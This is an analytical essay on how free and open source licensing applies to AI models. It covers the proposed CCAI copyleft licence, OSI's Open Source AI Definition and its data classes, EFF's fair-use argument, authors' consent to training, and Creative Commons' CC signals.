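The FSF, the Conservancy and Debian have argued about what deserves to be called free and what a project should distribute. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal tool that code authors could use themselves, the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence. The GPL's duties begin when someone passes on a copy of a program. The CCAI licence would extend its obligations to generative models trained on the code.

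*Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*, in Open Source For You, reports that a developer who trained on the code would have to publish the model's architecture and training data. Shanklin and colleagues expect this to give programmers more control, encourage open source AI and make it harder for companies to market closed systems as open. They concede that open AI systems carry a higher risk of misuse than ordinary software, and think the licence needs regulation alongside it. The licence still had no final text in June 2026, according to DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026), so it is unclear how the duties would apply to, for example, a company that trains a model and never releases it.

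Suppose the date library's author adopts this licence, and an AI developer collects her 200 lines along with millions of other files. Training on them would oblige the developer to publish the whole corpus. If the corpus includes novels and newspaper articles that the developer has no right to distribute, it can't comply unless it leaves out either the library or those works. In practice, the licence would refuse anyone who trains on unlicensed text and permit anyone who trains only on open material, which is probably close to what Shanklin and colleagues want.

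Different copyleft licences could also conflict. Creative Commons says that complying with its share-alike condition would mean releasing a model based on share-alike content, such as Wikipedia, under the same licence. The Linux kernel is under version 2 of the GPL, which doesn't allow those terms to replace its own. If both conditions applied to models, a developer who trained on the kernel and Wikipedia could not lawfully publish the result.

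The proposal depends on two assumptions about copyright. The first is that a model is a derivative work of the code it trained on, which no court had confirmed when DigiconAsia reported on the proposal. The second is that training is not fair use. If it is, the developer needs no permission and can ignore the licence. The second assumption matters more because training involves copying, and if that copying needs the owner's permission, the owner might be able to attach conditions to it even if the finished model isn't a derivative work.

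### Does fine-tuning make the weights the preferred form?

People who adapt an open-weight model rarely start from its training data. They fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing the training on a small set of their own examples. Few users could afford to repeat the pre-training, so for most of them the weights are far more useful than the data. If the preferred form is whatever people use to make changes, the weights seem to qualify. In *Training data access*, a forum participant also rejected the comparison between weights and compiled code, because a model's operations are exactly defined even if nobody knows the data.

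But most people fine-tune because they have no choice. The original developer has both the weights and the data, so what it does is a better test. To change a model's tone, it would probably fine-tune too. To remove a category of documents or correct the balance between languages, it would change the corpus for its next model. The preferred form therefore depends on the change, and a definition written for programs, which have one obvious source, doesn't settle which form counts. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how open source principles apply to weights.

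The claim that fine-tuning can't repair a model is weaker than its supporters suggest. The FSF's speakers presented it as their understanding, then listed the same point among their open questions. Zhou had planned a backdoor test but had not run it when the resolution was withdrawn. The case for including training data is much stronger when the goal is to study a model, because fine-tuning can't reveal which documents the developer used or whether it had the right to use them.

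Releasing the data wouldn't fully restore what the GPL guarantees for programs either. Hatta notes that even the highest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which covers 17 components including the raw datasets, doesn't ensure that a rebuilt model has identical weights. Exact rebuilding is possible at a smaller scale, and Hatta cites a method that exactly reproduced six open source models and one commercial one. For large language models, the main obstacle is the cost of retraining, so most people who received the full corpus could search it but not rebuild the model.

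### If almost nothing qualifies

According to Kühn, the Open Source Initiative decided against requiring free training data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. The participant in the draft 0.0.7 thread accepted that most models would fail such a requirement, but answered that most software is proprietary too. They thought a model trained on Wikipedia should pass because Wikipedia is openly licensed. The FSF's speakers likewise wanted a standard that people could work towards over the next forty years.

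Free software did begin with a standard that very little software met, but that standard was easier to meet. In an appendix to Zhou's proposal, Debian points out that individual programmers could write Emacs, an early free text editor, and call their own work free software. Today's volunteers can't easily train a large model, so they may not be able to build what they are defining.

Still, the models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on their openly licensed corpus, and released with it, now meet most of what the FSF asks for. A fully public training pipeline, such as OLMo's, isn't enough, because public data isn't always openly licensed. The objection that nothing could qualify is therefore much weaker for text and code. It remains strong for medical records and other private data, where even a willing developer can't publish the corpus.

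### Binding people who need no permission

A licence cannot impose duties on a developer whose copying is already lawful under a copyright exception. Authors have the best chance of imposing them where the law lets them withdraw their work from the exception. *Share Alike and ML*, from Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, describes a trade in which authors reserve their copyright and then offer developers broad permission to train in return for share-alike duties on the results. This could work in the European Union, whose exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) lets rights holders object to general-purpose use. Where the exception is unconditional, developers don't need the authors' permission and so have no reason to accept the duties.

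Some free software supporters don't want copyright to reach that far. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, argued that copyleft was supposed to subvert copyright rather than extend it. Free software developers often study how a proprietary system behaves, write down the rules and build a compatible replacement. If Debian declared all model output a derivative work of the training data, developers would find it harder to argue that such a replacement is independent. geofft also thought Glaser's rule would exclude any program written with the help of an AI tool, and expected that at least one package already in Debian contained such code. At FOSDEM, the FSF's speakers answered a similar complaint by saying they don't support the abuse of copyright but will use the system to protect freedom as long as it exists.

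AI may weaken copyleft even if training counts as infringement. Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a Python library that detects how text files are encoded. In March 2026 he used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five days, then released the new version under the MIT licence instead of the LGPL. One analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard had worked on the old code for a decade and couldn't claim to have started afresh. Hatta, who describes the case, leaves open whether the rewrite infringes copyright, but argues that copyleft used to rely on rewriting taking a lot of work. A licence like the CCAI would face the same problem, because a developer could have an AI rewrite the code and train on the new version.

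All this weakens the FSF and Debian's position less, because neither needs a court to enforce it. Debian can leave a model out of its main section without proving that anyone infringed copyright, and the FSF can refuse to call it free. That kind of pressure has worked before. The supporter who wrote to Debian's list recalled its part in the 2000 relicensing of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. But Qt's owner wanted Linux distributions to ship its product. AI companies publish their weights on hosting sites that don't apply Debian's rules, so those that don't need a place in Debian's archive lose little by keeping their training data secret.

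## The view that training data falls outside the norms

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, both think developers can build open AI from text they have no right to distribute. OSI holds that a developer can give users the freedoms of open source without publishing every document it trained on, as long as it describes what it withholds. The EFF's argument concerns copyright. It treats training as a way of studying a work, which doesn't require the author's permission. A person could accept one of these positions and reject the other.

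### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It takes the freedoms to use, study, modify and share from the Free Software Foundation, and like the GPL it ties them to the preferred form for making modifications. For a machine learning system, the Open Source Initiative counts three things as that form:

- the parameters, such as weights, on terms OSI approves;
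- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data, under a licence OSI approves;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

Data information is a description of all the training data, including data the developer can't share. The developer must explain where the data came from and how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list any data that are publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and state where to get them.

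These conditions apply equally to anything released as a "system", a "model" or "weights", so a developer that publishes only a weights file under Apache 2.0 doesn't meet OSI's definition. OpenAI's GPT-OSS would fail because OpenAI hasn't released open information about its training. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models while OSI was drafting it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licence terms.

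### Four classes of data

In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OSI sorts training data by what the law lets a developer do with them.

| Class | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Wikipedia articles | Share the data |
| Public | Web pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web | Say where to get the data |
| Obtainable | Stock photographs sold under licence | Say where to get the data, including for a fee |
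| Unshareable | Patients' medical records | Describe the data so fully that another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure |

The difference between open and public data is the right to redistribute copies. A participant in OSI's forum described a model trained on satellite images that anyone can download from a government server but that have no redistribution licence. The developer could publish its code, its weights and exact download instructions, but not the images. Under the final definition, those images count as public data, and the model can qualify as open source. OSI acknowledges that public data can disappear when links break, which is one reason it also wants a description of the data.

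OSI states the duty to share open data in its answers to questions, but the definition requires only a listing of publicly available data. Suppose a developer spends months correcting openly licensed transcripts and keeps the corrected version to itself. OSI's answers would require it to release that version, while the definition arguably lets it publish a description instead. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer and one of the definition's most persistent critics, wrote in a guide for reporters that the four classes of data amount to accepting "any data, or none", according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024).

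### Why OSI does not demand all the data

The Open Source Initiative argues mainly that requiring all training data to be freely shareable would keep open source AI very small. Its *How we passed the AI conundrums* describes such data as a small fraction of what powerful systems need. Open source developers would be limited to that fraction, while proprietary developers would keep training on other data as well. The rule would also keep open source AI out of medicine and other fields that rely on personal data.

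The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives legal reasons too. Patients may agree to let researchers train on their records but not publish them. EU law allows copying for text and data mining but not redistributing the copies. Countries also disagree about what is free of copyright. The Italian state, for example, claims rights over Michelangelo's *David*. Any large corpus will also contain some copyrighted documents by accident, and OSI doesn't think a model should lose its open source status when they are found.

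OSI also denies that training data are equivalent to source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone can rebuild it from the source. A model acquires its behaviour during training, and even its developer may struggle to repeat the process. OSI says its volunteers judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a model. But OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* reports that the same stage of drafting showed that studying and modifying these systems requires data. The volunteers' finding therefore supports ranking the data below the code, but does not by itself justify leaving some of the data out.

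OSI defends allowing private training data by comparing it to proprietary system libraries. Emacs counts as open source on a Mac even though Apple keeps parts of the operating system secret. A programmer with the source code of a Mac text editor can remove the calls to Apple's libraries and adapt the editor to a free system. In the same way, OSI argues, the developer of a model that detects bone cancer could publish its code, its method and an anonymised sample, and other people could train on their own X-rays. The definition doesn't require the sample, however. A defence of the definition on All Things Open, the site of the conference where OSI launched it, likens data information to the GPL's rules on source code, which let distributors leave out an operating system's standard libraries.

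*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's forum, rejects the comparison. It argues that users can run Emacs on a Mac and check what it does, and that Apple's libraries don't determine how Emacs edits text, whereas a model's training data shape everything it produces. Someone replying to the post gave the example of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that classifies a new case by looking up the most similar cases in its training data, so there is no model without the data. The same person thought the training code was more like the compiler, and the data more like the files that make up Emacs.

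For a large language model, this second comparison seems closer to me than OSI's, because nobody could replace an undisclosed collection of private text and expect to get the same model.

 OSI's comparison works better for a narrow task such as reading X-rays, where another hospital's images may well teach much the same thing.

OSI presents the definition as a minimum. Anyone who wants more can insist on models built only with open data, and a large buyer can ask to audit a developer's whole dataset before signing a contract.

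### Whether a description is enough

Johnston's *The Missing Third Leg* uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as its main example of the problem. OpenAI put the code and weights under the MIT licence and reported training on about 680,000 hours of audio. Outsiders got links to third-party sources and one file of subtitles for a few dozen television clips, so they can't verify the figure or find out what the audio contained. Whisper would probably fail version 1.0, because OpenAI also withheld the code that prepared the data. Even if OpenAI released that code with a thorough description of the data, outsiders couldn't check the description against the recordings.

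Claims about licences are also hard to check without the training data. If a developer says it removed every GPL-licensed file from its corpus, someone with the corpus can search it for the text of the GPL. With only the data information, they can read the filtering code and see what it was meant to remove, but can't tell whether the developer ran it on everything.

Zhou, who drafted Debian's unofficial policy on machine learning, raised a scientific objection in the same discussion. If a researcher changes Whisper's training code, trains on different audio and gets better results, the improvement may come from the audio. Only someone with the original data can run a controlled experiment to find out.

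Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, told a conference that data are essential for studying a system but are not the preferred form for modifying it. *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, another forum post, took this as an admission and argued that if people need the data to study a system, a definition that permits unshareable data can't also promise the freedom to study. OSI answers that users can understand a system's likely biases from a detailed description of the data, and can retrain the system without the unshareable part. Most users couldn't afford to retrain a large model, so they would have to rely on the description.

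The effect of not requiring developers to release training data depends on the class of data. An auditor can download public data and buy obtainable data if the price is reasonable. For medical records, a stricter definition would only stop the model from being called "open source". It wouldn't make an audit possible, because the developer still couldn't publish the records.

Several people looked for a compromise. *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]* suggested a "D-" label for models whose developers could not release the data for reasons outside their control. Karsten Wade, a long-time open source advocate, later proposed keeping only the open and public classes of data. Johnston supported this in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, partly because a publisher could charge so much for its archive that only rich companies could rebuild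 the model. Another supporter pointed out that Debian still couldn't host the public data, since public access doesn't include a right to redistribute. OSI kept all four classes.

### Whether the definition followed the industry

Critics also accuse OSI of accepting what the first AI developers had already done. *Squaring the Circle* argues that a demanding definition would encourage people to create missing open data, such as medical datasets that patients have agreed to share, just as the original definition did for software. Julia Ferraioli, an open source AI strategist at Amazon Web Services, also called for boldness. Johnston suspected that sponsors such as Google and Cisco had influenced the outcome. He wrote that working groups had voted to require training data, and that OSI later said the votes were never meant to be representative.

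Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, told Cassel that the definition could apply to AI unchanged, with training data as the source code. Stephen O'Grady, the industry analyst whose essay on AI's "conundrums" OSI was answering, agreed that without the data users can't study the whole system or modify it deeply. But he noted that the datasets are unwieldy and that developers often can't lawfully release them, and he doubted that the term "open source" should extend to AI at all.

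The accusation is only partly fair. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral all had models that failed OSI's test, so the definition requires much more disclosure than they were used to giving. But its only requirement about how developers acquire their data is that they disclose it, so a developer that copied millions of web pages without asking anyone can qualify if it discloses having done so.

OSI's claim that open data is scarce has also become weaker for text. Cassel reported that the French company Pleias released two trillion tokens of permissively licensed material in November 2024, weeks after the definition came out. OSI's own 2025 report lists the Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus from Kandpal and colleagues, among the year's encouraging developments.

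### No new version by December 2026

OSI has not revised the definition but has kept working on the data question. In January 2025, it and the think tank Open Future published a paper on data governance by Tarkowski (2025), and that October it held an online conference on the subject. OSI's 2025 report summarises the definition as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution isn't possible, which is stricter than the wording of version 1.0. Perens and Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, still opposed the definition a year after its release, according to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025).

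A review of sorts began in 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* describes a two-year programme with Duke University, whose workshops will explore "potential updates or revisions". Its launch sponsors include Red Hat, Amazon Web Services and Google. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes small discussions scheduled for October in Raleigh and Barcelona, whose participants may not reveal who said what. By early December, OSI had announced no draft of a new version.

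### Training as study

The EFF's argument concerns what copyright lets an author control. Applied to openly licensed work, it goes roughly like this:

1. Copyright gives authors control over copying, adapting and distributing their expression. It doesn't cover reading a work or learning from it.
2. Training extracts patterns from a very large number of works, such as which words tend to follow which.
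3. A computer has to copy the works to do this, but the copies serve the analysis, and US law has long treated copying of that kind as fair use.
4. Open licences allow people to use and study a work for any purpose, and even the GPL attaches no source code duty to copies that stay in-house.
5. The author's conditions therefore matter only if somebody passes on the work itself or an adaptation of it.

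On this argument, a developer who trains an AI model on the date library does the same thing as a programmer who reads the library and then writes a new calendar program.

The EFF's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) relies on the precedent of search engines, which copy web pages to index them. Copyright holders called those engines infringement machines too. *Fair Learning*, a law review article, argues that training sets contain millions of works with thousands of owners, so no developer could license them all, and a successful copyright claim would stop the training without getting the owners paid. The EFF thinks a licensing requirement would exclude open projects in particular, since the largest companies are the ones that could afford the fees.

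This position leaves authors little say over training. In 2025, the EFF fought technical standards and state laws that it believed would let rights holders control fair uses. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the defeat of GitHub contributors who had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of stripping the copyright notices from their code. The EFF had filed a brief against the contributors.

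### Where the comparison with reading breaks down

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning in its 2025 report. It pointed out that a student can't copy every book in a library and call it learning, and that people remember books imperfectly, while a computer makes exact copies and can then produce new material at enormous speed. The point about copying is hard to answer because training makes copies and reading doesn't, so the freedom to read can't justify training without fair use or a licence to excuse the copies. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *The Copyright Office Issues A Largely Disappointing Report On AI Training* (2025) also said it was false to equate crawlers with human readers. Another worried that if copyright reached tools for reading, company lawyers would soon attack those tools as well.

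Another difference is that a search engine sends people to the pages it has copied, while a model trained on romance novels can write competing ones. The Copyright Office thought this market dilution could count against fair use, and *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that one federal judge has entertained the theory. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* calls the theory unconstitutional because it would treat new works as harmful merely for belonging to the same genre, even when they copy nobody's expression. The EFF's reply to the Office, which appeared on Techdirt as *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training*, accuses the Office of making policy about the value of AI instead of applying precedent.

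*Fair Learning*'s point about licensing is weaker than it was. Developers can't negotiate with every author on the web, but they can now train on openly licensed text such as the Common Pile, although a model limited to that text may be worse.

Free software developers also recognise that reading code can have consequences. Programmers who want to replace a proprietary program often avoid looking at its code, so that nobody can accuse them of copying it. Pilgrim objected to the AI-assisted rewrite of chardet on similar grounds. Someone who studies the date library and then types out its 200 lines from memory, without the notice, has broken the MIT licence. So even if training is a form of study, that only justifies the learning, and a model that reproduces the library's code raises the same problem.

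Study also carries no duty of disclosure, since nobody has to publish a list of the books they have read. A company could accept everything the EFF argues and still keep its corpus secret, which OSI's definition rules out. But OSI needs something like the EFF's argument to be right. Its definition requires developers to disclose how they obtained their data, and if training on unlicensed text were unlawful, those who had done so would have to admit to breaking the law. Developers that used pirated books already face this problem. *Training on Trial* describes how one judge's ruling against such copies led to one of the largest settlements in the history of US copyright litigation.

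## The view that an open licence is not consent to training

If an AI developer trained only on openly licensed code, kept every licence notice and published the whole corpus, it would largely satisfy the FSF, and on the EFF's argument it would never have needed permission. Some of the programmers whose code is in the corpus would still object. They chose their licences before anybody trained language models on public code, so they never had the chance to agree or refuse. They may accept that the developer followed the licence and still think it should have asked them.

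Developers often rely on a licence instead of asking for consent. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of tests for code models that draws on GitHub projects, includes a questionnaire about how its developers collected the data. When asked whether the programmers had consented, the developers wrote "We did not ask for consent directly" and pointed to the permissive licences, and they hadn't notified anyone.

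BigCode, a project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, was more cautious. It built The Stack, a large corpus of permissively licensed code, and trained the StarCoder models on it. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), the organisers took an open source licence as a sign that the author was willing to have the code reused. But many authors had chosen their licences before code models became common, so the project also let repository owners have their code removed.

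### What the licences cover

On the wording alone, developers have the better case. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis of generative AI, notes that the basic Creative Commons grant lets people reproduce, share and adapt a work. Those rights cover every stage from compiling a dataset to training and deploying a model, so a developer has express permission unless another term in the licence narrows the grant. The licence's phrase "now known or hereafter devised" seems to strengthen this reading, because the licensor agreed in advance to technology that did not exist yet.

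The clause that Kandpal and colleagues quote is about "media and formats". It plainly lets someone turn a printed textbook into an app for a device that didn't exist when the book was written, but it is a stretch to call a language model a new format for the textbook. The permission to train comes mostly from licences such as CC BY not restricting the purposes for which a work can be used, and the lack of a restriction doesn't show that the author considered training. Kandpal and colleagues concede this, and call their own use of openly licensed text a "substantial first step" towards ethical training data.

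Creative Commons has reached a similar position in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026). It accepts that people often read its licences as permission to train, and that this follows from how it designed them. It adds that it did not have AI on the present scale in mind at the time, and that some licensors are comfortable with training while others are not.

The gap between what a licence allows and what people expected was already visible in 2019, when news broke that IBM had built a facial recognition dataset largely from CC-licensed photographs on Flickr. *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), by Anna Tumadóttir, the head of Creative Commons, recalls that the organisation responded at the time that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. The photographer also chose the licence, and the people in the photographs may never have agreed to anything.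 Code rarely involves such third parties, but its authors may also care what a model is for. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) says developers are probably using freely shared content to train models for law enforcement and even military combat.

### A volunteer who changes her mind

Suppose a volunteer released a date library under the MIT licence in 2012. In 2026 she learns that a company is collecting public code to train a model, and she objects.

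The company can answer that the MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the notice. The licence doesn't limit the purpose, though it contains nothing like the "hereafter devised" clause. In 2012 she accepted that strangers could sell her work or build it into secret products. An arms manufacturer could have used the library all along, and few free software developers would have thought she had grounds to stop it. Nobody who gives permission to everyone can foresee every use, and if unforeseen uses fell outside the permission, people couldn't rely on open licences.

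She replies that she was thinking of people who would call the library's functions from their own programs, keep her name in a file and occasionally send back a fix, as the user who corrected the leap years did. A company that trains on the library uses her code as an example of how programmers write code, and the model's users may never learn that it exists. According to *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers in most other fields ask people to agree to specific purposes, for example when they collect stem cells. One programmer in the paper's survey wanted the same for code, "including even MIT licensed open source code" from before language models spread.

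Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. Permission that can't be taken back protects people who have already built on the work, such as the company with the 50,000-line accounting program, which would be in trouble if she could withdraw the licence. A developer that hasn't yet collected the library has built nothing on it, and would lose very little by leaving 200 lines out of a corpus. So free software communities could keep refusing to let her revoke the licence and still expect AI developers to respect her objection, though the licence doesn't require it. Kempf's search for VLC's contributors is a precedent of sorts, because he kept asking people even when he thought the law probably didn't require it.

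The objection is harder to respect when other people have worked on the library. The user who fixed its handling of leap years may be happy for a model to learn from the fix. BigCode let the owner of a repository decide for everyone in it. This is practical, but it gives other contributors no say. Hughes and colleagues also note that anyone may have copied permissively licensed code into another repository, where the original author's request doesn't cover it.

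Her case would be much weaker if she had released the library this year, because anyone who picks the MIT licence now can easily find out that AI developers train on public code. The consent argument therefore applies mainly to older work, although someone who joins an old project today still has to accept its licence, whatever they think of AI.

### Why a "no AI training" clause breaks the rules

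The volunteer could make her wishes clear by forbidding AI training in the next version. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) urged developers to state whether models may train on their code, and asked whether the community should revise its licences. But with a ban, her library would no longer be open source. The sixth criterion of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition forbids licences that exclude a field of activity, and gives business and genetic research as examples. The FSF's freedoms to run a program for any purpose and to study it also count against a ban.

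The author of Remind, a calendar program under version 2 of the GPL, set a milder condition, stating in the README that nobody may train a model on the source code unless all the model's output is released under the same licence. In *Is it free software?*, a February 2026 discussion on LWN, rfontana (2026) was initially inclined to think that the clause made the program non-free, and raised the possibility that it contradicted the GPL. If the clause is a real restriction, other projects under the same version of the GPL can't safely combine their code with Remind's, because the GPL doesn't let them pass on extra restrictions.

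Another participant argued that a complete ban on training would violate the freedoms to study and to share modified versions. For example, it would forbid a programmer from training a small model on a single program and publishing the output under that program's licence, even though this would not harm copyleft. The participant thought a narrower clause that respected the freedoms might be possible. They added that if copyright law doesn't let authors control training, a ban would need a contract that users accept by clicking, which free software developers have historically avoided.

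A third participant, like the EFF, treated training as a way of studying a program. This is convincing for a researcher who wants to understand Remind, but less so for a company that collects it with millions of other files and has no particular interest in how it works. But the rule against excluding uses protects the company too, whether or not training counts as study. The rule is practical because a Linux distribution combines thousands of programs. If every author could exclude a purpose they disliked, users would have to check thousands of lists of exclusions before using the distribution.

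Proposals to restrict training through Creative Commons licences face the same difficulty. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) suggests an "NT" (no train) version, but doubts that authors could enforce it while developers keep their datasets secret. Creative Commons explained in April 2026 that it had deliberately limited its licences to what copyright covers. Anyone who adds restrictions to one may no longer present the work as CC-licensed, because people need to know what the label means without reading the small print. Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026) therefore largely keeps its earlier advice to choose the most flexible licence that suits the work. Hollich (2026) explains in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* that stricter licences get in the way of human readers and do little to stop AI developers. Some publishers have nevertheless moved towards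 stricter licences. The computing society ACM now recommends one that bars commercial use and adaptations, according to Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026).

The rule against restricting use can look one-sided to programmers. BigCode released StarCoder under a licence that forbids certain uses of the model, while programmers whose code it was trained on couldn't forbid any use without leaving open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition also rejects such limits on models, so the rule is consistent. But a volunteer who objects to training still can't write that objection into her licence and call her code open source.

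### What contributors say they want

Most of the evidence on how programmers feel about this comes from small groups. Xu and colleagues surveyed 32 people, mostly researchers, who knew code models well. They first asked participants to define ethically sourced code generation in their own words. Nearly half mentioned licensing or copyright, and 19% mentioned consent. Six of the 32 had asked BigCode to remove their code from The Stack, and three of those six said developers should use code only if its authors opt in. Most participants would give up no more than 10% of a model's accuracy to have it ethically sourced.

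BigCode found milder views in its own consultations. In early 2023 its members held interviews and workshops with 50 people, including software engineers and research scientists. Most felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed work, and none wanted to opt out, but they wanted to know about it and have a choice. However, 44 people had opted out by the time the project prepared StarCoder's data. Some preferred opt-in or thought it unfair to use their code without payment. Others worried about legal liability or thought their code was too poor to learn from.

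Neither result is strong evidence of how many open source authors would refuse. The workshops took place at events about open data and data rights, which probably attracted people who like sharing. Only people who had heard of The Stack could opt out of it, and they had about three months to do so. In the survey, 12% of the opted-out programmers responded, compared with 3.3% of the people invited earlier, so strong objectors are likely overrepresented.

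Projects have also explained their views when deciding whether to accept AI-written patches. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of such policies, found 24 projects that cited uncertainty about copyright or licensing. Others objected on ethical grounds. The developers of postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, wrote that companies build models "usually without consent from or compensation for creators of the source material". In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), a maintainer of the Shoelace web library calls the ethics of the training sources "very questionable". These policies concern what code a project accepts, and a project can refuse AI patches without objecting to models training on its own code.

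People who build AI may be poor judges of what authors would accept. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the views of practitioners and the public on whether companies should train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. It suggests that practitioners see asking for permission as slow and expensive, while the public may not think better AI products justify companies profiting from unpaid work.

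Creative Commons reports similar disagreement among people who share their work. Some regard any attempt to control AI beyond the reach of copyright as a betrayal of openness, and others regard it as essential. When opinion is this divided and thousands of people have chosen the same licence for different reasons, a developer can't tell from the licence what any one of them thinks about training.

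### CC signals

Creative Commons tried to let people state their wishes without changing their licences. In June 2025 it published a draft of CC signals, a set of standard requests to AI developers. The steward of a collection, such as a library or an archive, would choose one of four, which *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* lists:

- credit, meaning that the developer cites the collection;
- credit and a direct contribution, in money or in kind;
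- credit and a contribution to the wider commons;
- credit and openness, meaning that the developer releases its model, code or data.

None of the four signals lets the steward refuse. The draft relied on a separate technical standard for refusal, which lets a website tell crawlers that it doesn't want AI developers to use its content. A signal would then state the terms for an exception. If a collection had many contributors, Creative Commons made the steward responsible for consulting them. The signal's legal effect would have varied between countries.

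Stephen Downes, a writer on online education, objected that the draft had no legal force and made sharing transactional, because developers could use the content only if they gave something back. A participant in *Chime on your thoughts on CC Signals*, a discussion among open education supporters, called the draft a reversal for an organisation that used to help people share, and doubted it would do much good until it was enforceable. Verhulst was more favourable in *A New Social Contract for AI?* and saw a place for declarations and social pressure in governing AI.

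SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a test version of CC signals would appear in November 2025, but it did not. In April 2026 Creative Commons wrote that its community had said that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". The following month it announced that credit would become a requirement and that it was developing a tool for setting conditions on access to whole collections, with public-interest uses exempt. After a workshop that it described in *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*, it decided to begin with a few organisations that look after large collections.

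By November 2026 CC signals had become a standard contract for organisations to use when offering bulk access to their collections, for example as a dataset download, according to *Advancing CC Signals* (2026). Several organisations exploring early adoption met in Chicago that month, at a meeting where the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and MIT Open Learning were among those represented. Creative Commons plans to release the first public test version in early 2027.

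### Whether a request can work as a norm

Free software communities follow several rules that no court would enforce, including the sign-off on patches and the principles for enforcing the GPL. But a maintainer can reject a patch without a sign-off, and a company that ignores a polite letter about the GPL knows it may be sued. An AI developer that has already copied what it needs is under much less pressure to honour a request, and if it keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

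BigCode is the best evidence that requests can work anyway. It removed code because the owners asked, even though the code was under permissive licences. It also published its corpus, gave programmers a tool for searching it and wanted their goodwill. Requests are therefore most likely to influence open projects that release their data, which tend to be the most careful already. Companies that hide their data have much less reason to listen to a single author. Creative Commons itself argues for signals, in *RightsCon 2026*, on the grounds that norms have power only when people act collectively.

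The new contract gives stewards some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a complete, regularly updated copy of a large collection has a reason to accept conditions. But a crawler that copies the public pages one by one hasn't signed anything, and anyone who already has a CC-licensed article can keep sharing it under the licence.

The contract also leaves the decision to the steward rather than to the people who wrote the material. For code, the steward might be Software Heritage, a non-profit archive. A participant in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Creative Commons launches CC Signals* wrote that the archive was very interested in a standard for authors' preferences, and that its task was probably easier because software has more mature tools and processes. If Software Heritage adopted the contract, AI developers that wanted its whole archive might have to credit it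 or help fund it, but the volunteer from 2012 would still need another way to refuse.

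## Whether licence conditions bind training, weights and outputs

Licence conditions bind only people who need the licence, so they do not apply to training that a copyright exception covers. This test decides most of the dispute over training data, and the main copyleft licences include it in their definitions. Version 3 of the GPL places duties on people who "propagate" or modify a program, and defines both as acts that would need permission under copyright law. CC BY-SA defines adapted material in much the same way.

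### One file and one article

Suppose an open-weight developer copies two works into its training corpus. One is leap.c, a 200-line file under version 3 of the GPL, and the other is Wikipedia's article on the Gregorian calendar, under CC BY-SA. The developer trains a model on the corpus and publishes the weights, and other people use the model to generate text and code. The test can give a different result at each step.

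| Step | Who needs a licence | What the GPL file requires | What the CC BY-SA article requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying into a private corpus | The developer, unless an exception covers training | Nothing, while the copies stay in-house | Nothing, until somebody shares the material |
| Publishing the weights | The developer, if the weights contain a copy or an adaptation | Notices, GPL terms and source code | Credit, plus share-alike for an adaptation |
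| Publishing an output | Whoever publishes it, if it reproduces protected expression | Notices, GPL terms and source code | Credit, plus share-alike for an adaptation |

Most of the lawsuits have been about copying for training, but for openly licensed work this is the step that raises the fewest legal problems. Even if no copyright exception applies, the GPL lets anyone make and run copies they don't pass on "without conditions", and CC BY-SA requires credit only when somebody shares the material. A developer that loses a fair use argument is therefore in very little trouble for copying leap.c, though it would be in serious trouble for copying a novel.

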